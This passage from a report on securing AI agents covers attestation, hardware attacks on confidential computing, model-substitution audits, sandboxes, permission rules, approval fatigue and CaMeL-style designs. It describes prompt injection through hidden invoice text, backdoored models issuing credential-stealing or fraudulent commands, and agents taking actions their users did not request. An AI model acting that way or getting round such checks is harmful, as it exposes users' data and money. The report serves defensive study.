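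Hosts of open models offer similar protection to anyone with an API key. Chutes uses Intel and NVIDIA hardware and documents remote attestation and checks on the software that each server loads. Phala's *GPU TEEs is Alive on OpenRouter* describes protected models that customers can reach through OpenRouter. An accountant who uses a model this way should find out where the encryption ends. If it ends at the router, the router can still read and alter everything that passes through it, however well the host protects the model.

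### Signatures, public logs and statistical tests

Attestation is not the only way to check a remote model:

| Method | What it can establish | What it misses | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation of the whole server | Which software handled the request | Harmful behaviour in that software | 1–3% of throughput, if well configured |
| Signed replies | That the provider sent exactly this command | A dishonest provider, and anyone reading the traffic | Almost no delay |
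| Public log of versions | That every customer sees the same list of software | Faults that nobody has noticed | Not measured separately |
| Statistical test | Whether a batch of replies fits the promised model | A single altered reply | Under 16 cents and 2–8 minutes on a graphics card |

Luo's group had already shown that signing the executable part of a reply defeats a dishonest router. But Wu and colleagues point out that the protection depends on exactly what the provider signs. If a signature covered a command but not the request it answered, a router could deliver a genuine command from another conversation. Xie and colleagues add that agents may act on the first part of a reply before the rest has arrived, so a signature at the end would come too late.

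A public log prevents an operator from secretly giving one customer a special version of the software. Each release adds an entry that the operator cannot later remove without detection, and the customer's computer rejects any measurement that isn't in the log. The operator could still publish a harmful version, which could go unnoticed if nobody reads it.

Statistical tests need no cooperation from the provider. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, score each reply by how surprising it would be if the promised model had written it:

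*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σ*σ*ₜ²)

Here *s*ₜ is the surprise of token *t*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the promised model assigns to it. *H*ₜ is the expected surprise at that point, and *σ*ₜ² is the variance of the surprise. Honest hosts use different temperatures and other settings, which shift the scores of all their replies together. The test therefore finds the temperature at which the batch looks most normal, then counts the replies that still score above 3 and flags the host if there are too many.

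The researchers tried this on 26 apparently honest hosts of Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B. With 200 requests per audit, no host had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. When a different model wrote 10% of the replies, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and 99% of the time in the median setting.

The audit did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. One deployment of Qwen3.6-27B passed as Qwen3.8-27B at least 93% of the time on longer replies, even when it produced a quarter of the replies and the audit used 400 requests. This substitution would save a provider little money, since the two models are the same size.

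The tester also needs the promised model's weights, so customers can't run this test on a closed model. The test flags a provider only if at least six to nine of its 200 replies look odd, depending on the model and settings. It can therefore detect a provider that cuts costs on many requests, but not one that alters a single command for one accountant.

### Attacks on the hardware

Attestation is reliable only while the chip's secrets stay protected, and several teams have broken that protection. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built a device for under $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract a signing key from an Intel machine that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date. With the key, they could sign false attestations on any computer. They also presented an NVIDIA report from another machine as their own, so an application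 that served a language model passed the checks while running without protection.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) brought the cost of parts down to $159 with a board that drops selected writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. An attacker who installs the board can start a machine containing a backdoor and have it produce a valid Intel attestation for someone else's trusted software. Installation takes minutes, and the rest of the attack happens in software.

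Other attacks don't require physical access to the server. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two on AMD servers. In Mior, an attacker interferes with the chip's start-up so that part of the table protecting its memory stays blank. The researchers could then read and change a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In a separate test, they made a malicious machine report a harmless one's measurement. The attacker must already control the server's virtual machine software and its BIOS, the firmware that starts it. AMD planned to send server makers its full firmware fix in December 2026. Skyfall, the second attack, recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine.

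An attacker can divert an attested connection even if the chip has not failed. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar found ways to make a client verify a genuine server but encrypt its data to a compromised one. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. WhatsApp's system was among those affected.

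How much these attacks matter depends on whom the customer is worried about. The thieves in the Dragos study worked over the internet and could not have fitted a board to a server, so a TEE would have made their work much harder. An operator who owns the building has the access and time to fit one. Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from what their protection covers, and Chuang and colleagues advise customers to make sure they trust their cloud. If a host rents machines from strangers, physical attacks undermine most of what a TEE promises. Apple's record of individual machines and its second vendor's hardware address this weakness, though not every host can afford them.

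Customers also have to trust the chip maker, which could sign a false statement that they couldn't tell from a true one. Outsiders can do little to check the chips. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of NVIDIA's protection, describes it as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

Even perfect hardware would prove only which program is running, which Xie and colleagues describe as "code identity, not benignity". A flaw in that program can still expose requests, as the NEAR AI breach showed.

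### A known file on someone else's computer

Attestation is most useful when the host runs open weights. Suppose a host's measured software contains the hash of Qwen3.8-27B's weights and refuses to load any other file. The accountant's laptop can then confirm that the remote machine is using the same file that anyone can download. The host can't swap the model or rewrite a command for one customer without breaking the hardware's security or exploiting a flaw in the software. Other people's tests of the file also apply to the hosted copy, and an investigator can download the weights and rerun a suspicious turn.

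With a closed model, attestation could show that the weights had not changed since last week, but no outsider could examine them. With an open model, the customer has to check what the attestation covers. If it covers only the program that runs the model, the host can load different weights undetected. If it leaves out the chat template, the host can add hidden instructions.

This arrangement puts the accountant in nearly the same position as someone running the model at home, who is still exposed to backdoors in the weights and instructions hidden in invoices. The host can still see the traffic pattern and withdraw the service, though the accountant could move the same model to another host.

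Model size is a further obstacle. Asad and Grunseid tested servers with eight B200 cards, which together have about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory. Kimi K3.1 Pro would nearly fill that even at four bits per parameter, leaving little room for prompts. A host would probably have to spread the model over several servers, and the researchers did not measure the overhead of protecting traffic between servers.

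## How far can limits on permissions replace trust in the model?

The accountant cannot reliably establish that a model is honest, wherever it runs, but can decide what the agent can do. If the agent's account cannot open the old configuration file, it doesn't matter whether a provider, a backdoor or a stranger's email made the model try. Security engineers therefore often recommend putting the main trust boundary between the model and its permissions. Caimito Agile Life's *A Useful AI Model Can Still Carry a Backdoor* (2026) applies this argument to the backdoored model that ProjectDiscovery ran in Codex. The model could request a credential-stealing script, but the theft also required an environment that allowed the command and the upload.

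Limits on permissions rest on two principles. Least privilege means giving a program only the access its job requires, and complete mediation means checking that access every time the program uses it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) takes both from a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder and applies them to tool calls. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent's permissions should change as its task changes.

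Unit 42 distinguishes soft defences, such as instructions and injection filters, from hard ones, such as removing a tool. But removing the email tool may not stop an agent from sending email if it can still run shell commands. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that people rarely achieve least privilege in practice, and that agents often choose a more powerful tool than the job needs.

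### Six limits for the accountant's agent

Most limits work the same way whether a harmful call comes from a hostile provider, a backdoored model or a prompt injection, so the table groups the three. Its last column covers a provider that only reads what it receives.

| Limit | Harmful calls from any of the three | A provider reading prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account and sandbox | Cannot reach files outside the sandbox | Never receives those files |
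| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Can do only what the credential allows until it expires | Can steal a credential, but not use it for long |
| Secrets kept out of the model's input | Can use a connected service, but not copy its key | Never receives the key |
| Allowed network destinations | Cannot send data to other addresses | No protection, because the provider is an allowed destination |
| Fixed rules for tool calls | Cannot make a call that breaks a rule | Protection only if a rule blocks the agent from reading the data |
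| Human approval | Fail if the person notices | Little protection, unless the person also approves what the agent reads |

A sandbox stops the programs inside it from reaching the rest of the computer. Codex has the operating system enforce one on every command it starts, including package managers and test programs. Caimito Agile Life warns that limiting where an agent can write doesn't necessarily limit what it can read. The accountant could create a separate user account containing only the invoice folders. A hostile command run from that account could still steal or delete invoices, but it couldn't open another client's ledger.

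Credentials can be limited in time as well as scope. *SafeHarness* (2026) describes a harness that issues a signed token for each tool, with an expiry time and a maximum number of uses. If the accountant has 40 invoices to file, a token that allows 40 uploads and expires that evening will be useless to someone who finds it in a provider's logs a week later. These limits offer less protection against an attacker who controls the agent while it is working.

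A credential vault keeps the key away from the agent. The agent names the service it wants to use, and the vault adds the key and makes the request. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) tested one commercial vault. The agent completed a request without holding a reusable key, and the vault sent no key to unrelated addresses. A vault would have left the thieves in the Dragos study with no keys to steal from the prompts. But a hijacked agent can still ask the vault to download every file in the firm's cloud storage, so the vault must also limit what the agent can request.

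A list of allowed network destinations works less well when an allowed service can carry data to anyone. An agent that can send email can attach the client list to a message, and one that can upload files to the accountant's cloud storage company may be able to send them to an attacker's account there. Unit 42 also recommends limiting the websites an agent can read, which keeps out some injected instructions. The accountant can't limit incoming email to known senders without missing invoices from new suppliers.

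Fixed rules can check the details of a tool call. *ToolFence* (2026) uses a separate model call to turn the user's request into rules before the agent reads any outside text. For a payment, a rule can require the recipient or the amount to come from a particular source. The accountant's rules could take the bank account from the firm's supplier register and the amount from the invoice, so an invoice with a thief's bank details could not redirect the payment.

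Outside text can't influence those rules, but a backdoored model or dishonest provider could write them too loosely. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that a request may be ambiguous, and that someone may manipulate a prompt to request broader permissions than the user intended. An office that repeats the same few tasks can write the rules itself instead of relying on a model. A monitor like the one tested on SilentCall can then judge calls that the rules don't cover.

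### What a "provably secure" guardrail proves

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, go further and offer a proof. Their system translates each proposed action into a logical formula and combines it with the current state and a fixed set of safety rules:

*C* = *s* ∧ *j* ∧ Φ

Here *s* is the state, *j* is the action, Φ is the set of rules, and ∧ means "and". A program called a solver looks for values that make all three true at once. If it finds none, the system blocks the action.

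In one test, an agent could transfer no more than 500 units of money a day. If it had already transferred 400 and asked to transfer another 150, the solver would find that the total of 550 contradicts the limit. A checker that looked at each transfer separately would allow both.

The theorem is that if the system starts in a state that obeys the rules, it will obey them after every later action. The proof is by induction. A blocked action leaves the state unchanged, and an allowed action leads to a state that the solver has found consistent with the rules. The proof does not depend on the model being honest, so it covers backdoors, dishonest providers and prompt injection.

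But it does assume that the formula accurately describes everything the action will do, and that the agent can neither bypass the check nor change the rules. The first assumption is the hardest to meet. A bank transfer has a few well-defined effects, whereas a shell command that runs an unfamiliar script could do almost anything. The solver also needs to find only one consistent set of values, so if the formula left out the currency of a payment, the solver could choose one that kept the total below the limit.

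The researchers acknowledge that their system proves compliance with the written rules, which is weaker than proving safety. A 500-unit limit allows a payment of 499 to a thief unless another rule forbids it. Their tests were also small, covering only a money-transfer task and a 12-step attempt to take confidential data out of a simulated company. The system made no errors on the transfer task with any of the five models that produced valid runs. The solver took 0.44 milliseconds on average, excluding the time the model took to write its request.

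### Approval and fatigue

Human approval makes most sense for actions that the accountant can't undo, such as payments, deletions and outgoing email. If the harness asks about everything, users stop reading the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt hadn't given the user enough information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

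People also approve actions that they had a fair chance to refuse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending, sending, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day.

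In that group, 148 of the agent's 245 unrequested actions (about 60%) went through, and the participants had approved 133 of those. People who approved every action separately blocked 20 percentage points more, so about 40% still went through. The participants had no money or files of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than the accountant would be. Still, too many unrequested actions went through for approval to be the only protection.

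Experience doesn't seem to stop developers from approving agents' actions without looking closely. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who knew of none, perhaps because they used agents more heavily.

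*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares ways to reduce the number of approval prompts. "Always allow" gradually gives the agent more freedom than the user may realise. Approving everything inside a sandbox works if the sandbox is configured correctly. The accountant could let the agent file documents there without asking, and review only payments and outgoing messages. The approval prompt should show the recipient, the amount and any change in bank details, taken directly from the tool call, because a hostile router or model can write a reassuring explanation.

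### Keeping instructions apart from data

Prompt injection works because an agent reads its user's instructions and a stranger's text in the same input. In 2023, Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between two models, and in 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues developed the idea into a system called CaMeL. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works. For the accountant's invoice, the steps would be roughly these:

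1. A planning model reads only the accountant's request and writes a short program: find the supplier's latest email, extract the invoice number, and save the attachment under that number.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the invoice number.
3. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. It records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks those records against security policies.

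The hidden white text in the invoice reaches only the second model. That model might return the wrong invoice number, but it can't add an upload to a program that the planner has already written. This protection fails if the planner is backdoored or a provider rewrites the planner's reply, because the upload could then be in the program from the start.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found flaws in CaMeL's tracking, including one that could leak a secret one bit at a time through repeated attempts. They designed a small programming language for agents and used a proof checker to verify that secret data cannot affect public output, except through whether the program finishes. Randori, their agent for banking tasks, resisted attack in all but 2 of 1,296 attacked runs.

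Both failures came from the same task. The user told the agent to read a file and pay whoever it named, but the attacker had replaced the file. Randori's planner can decide in advance to trust particular outside data, and it had to do so for this task. Removing that ability blocked the attack but lowered the share of tasks Randori completed by 10 to 12 percentage points.

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, use labels in an agent that keeps its usual loop. Each piece of information has a set of people who may read it (*R*) and a level of trust (*t*). When the agent combines two pieces, the result takes the stricter label:

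(*R*, *t*) ∧ (*R*′, *t*′) = (*R* ∩ *R*′, min(*t*, *t*′))

An agent that had read a client's ledger could email its contents only to people allowed to see that ledger. But after reading one untrusted email, the agent might be unable to make payments for the rest of the session. APPA avoids this by having a temporary copy of the agent read the email and return only values in a fixed format, such as a number within a set range. The copy could still return a false amount, but it couldn't pass on a new instruction. APPA's checks treat the model as untrusted, so they also limit a backdoored model or a dishonest provider.

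Agents that work from screenshots are harder to protect because a planner cannot predict what will be on the screen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, have the planner write a program with many branches, such as one for closing a cookie notice if it appears. A second model identifies which case applies from the screenshot. An attacker can't add a branch but can influence which one the program takes. In the tests, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice got the agent to click through to the attacker's site. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, has the same limitation.

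Foerster and colleagues suggest applying this division with a closed remote model as the planner and a local open model to process the screenshots. The provider would then receive the accountant's request but not the screenshots, and the accountant would still get the stronger model's planning.

### When the result is correct

The SilentCall experiment showed that a correctly filed invoice can hide a harmful command. *SINGED* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents reach a correct result by running a harmful program. The researchers gave agents ordinary jobs, such as removing personal details from a document or converting a table, and three programs that could do each job. All three produced the same correct output, but one also did something forbidden, such as sending data out or reading an unrelated file. In a real precedent, someone copied the description and functions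 of OpenAI's Privacy Filter to another Hugging Face repository and added software that stole information.

Across 20 models and 1,500 trials, agents ran the counterfeit program 167 times and produced a correct result every time. In 162 of those trials, the counterfeit was first in the list. Seven models never chose it when they had alternatives, but they ran it in 55 of 175 trials when it was the only program available, so their earlier choices did not show that they would refuse to run it.

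Xu and colleagues also prove that checking the output cannot solve this problem. If a safe run and a harmful run return the same output for the same request, anyone who sees only the request, input and output must judge both alike. If the two are equally likely, no method based on the output can identify the harmful run more than half the time.

Permission limits work much better in this case. Even when the agent has chosen the wrong program, a sandbox can block an upload or a read of an unrelated file, and its log would record the attempt.

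### Harm that the permissions allow

Some attacks need only the permissions the task requires. Suppose the accountant lets the agent pay registered suppliers up to $500 a day. A backdoored model could pay a genuine $480 invoice twice, on separate days, or an attacker who had broken into a supplier's email could send a plausible invoice for work the supplier never did. If the fraudster is a registered supplier, even the bank account is correct. Each payment passes the sandbox, the network list and the rules, and the accountant may approve it because it looks like any other.

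The limits still restrict the loss. If the accountant reconciles the accounts every 20 working days, the agent can lose at most $10,000 before the next check. A rule against paying the same invoice number twice would prevent the simplest fraud, and comparing each invoice with an order or delivery record would catch more. A firm uses the same controls for an employee with access to its bank account.

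Permission limits protect less well against harmful code, because the code may do its damage later and on another machine. A coding agent needs permission to edit a project, and a backdoored model can use that permission to leave out one security check. The sandbox allows this because it is an ordinary edit to a permitted file. When someone later installs the finished program on a server, it runs with the server's permissions. Luo and colleagues showed with their router how easily such flaws can pass the public tests. Anyone who uses an untrusted model to write code therefore still needs careful review and independent security tests, though neither finds every flaw.

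### What tight limits cost

People use agents because they can deal with situations nobody planned for, so an agent that can do only what its user specified in advance may not be worth having. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this objection. Its 60 open-ended shopping, coding and household tasks require the agent to follow useful instructions it finds along the way. For instance, a shop's website might tell the agent to log in before paying, then email it a one-time code. CaMeL, which fixes its program before the agent sees any of these instructions, completed none of the tasks.

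The table compares CaMeL with later systems and with two other defences that Li and colleagues tested. Progent updates which tools an agent can use as the task proceeds, and DRIFT checks departures from an initial plan. The ranges cover different models. Where the researchers reported runs without attacks separately, the completion rates come from those runs.

| System and test | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed with protection | Tasks completed without it |
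|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, 16 banking tasks | 0% | 37.5% | 67–71%, with policy checks off |
| Randori, the same banking tasks | 0.2% | 65–75% | Not tested |
| APPA, 20 office tasks | 0% | 88–90% | 90–92.5% |
| CaMeL, 60 open-ended tasks | 0% | 0% | 10–60% |
| Progent, the same open-ended tasks | 0–1.7% | 3–25% | 10–60% |
| DRIFT, the same open-ended tasks | 0.8–5.9% | 12–37% | 10–60% |

APPA's result suggests that protection can come with few drawbacks when the work is predictable and somebody has written suitable rules. But Kravchenko and colleagues designed both the office tasks and the rules, and nobody has reported how APPA does on Li's open-ended tasks. No attacks succeeded in APPA's tests, but these were repeated runs of only 44 task designs, including those in a second set of tests, so new kinds of task could still expose weaknesses.

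Agents that work from screenshots lose more performance under such limits. Foerster and colleagues report that their design keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. They tested it on the 109 tasks the model had completed without protection and counted a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded, which assumes that somebody can pick out the successful attempt. With protection, the model completed 28% of the tasks on the first attempt.

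The objection is therefore strong for open-ended work on a computer full of private files, but much weaker for filing invoices. An agent that researches unfamiliar websites can have wide freedom on a disposable machine with no secrets or payment access, while a separate agent pays suppliers under strict rules. Users may also delegate more when limits are in place. In the coding-agent survey, developers described what would persuade them to give their agents more autonomy, and more than half of their answers were about being able to limit, observe or undo the agents' actions.
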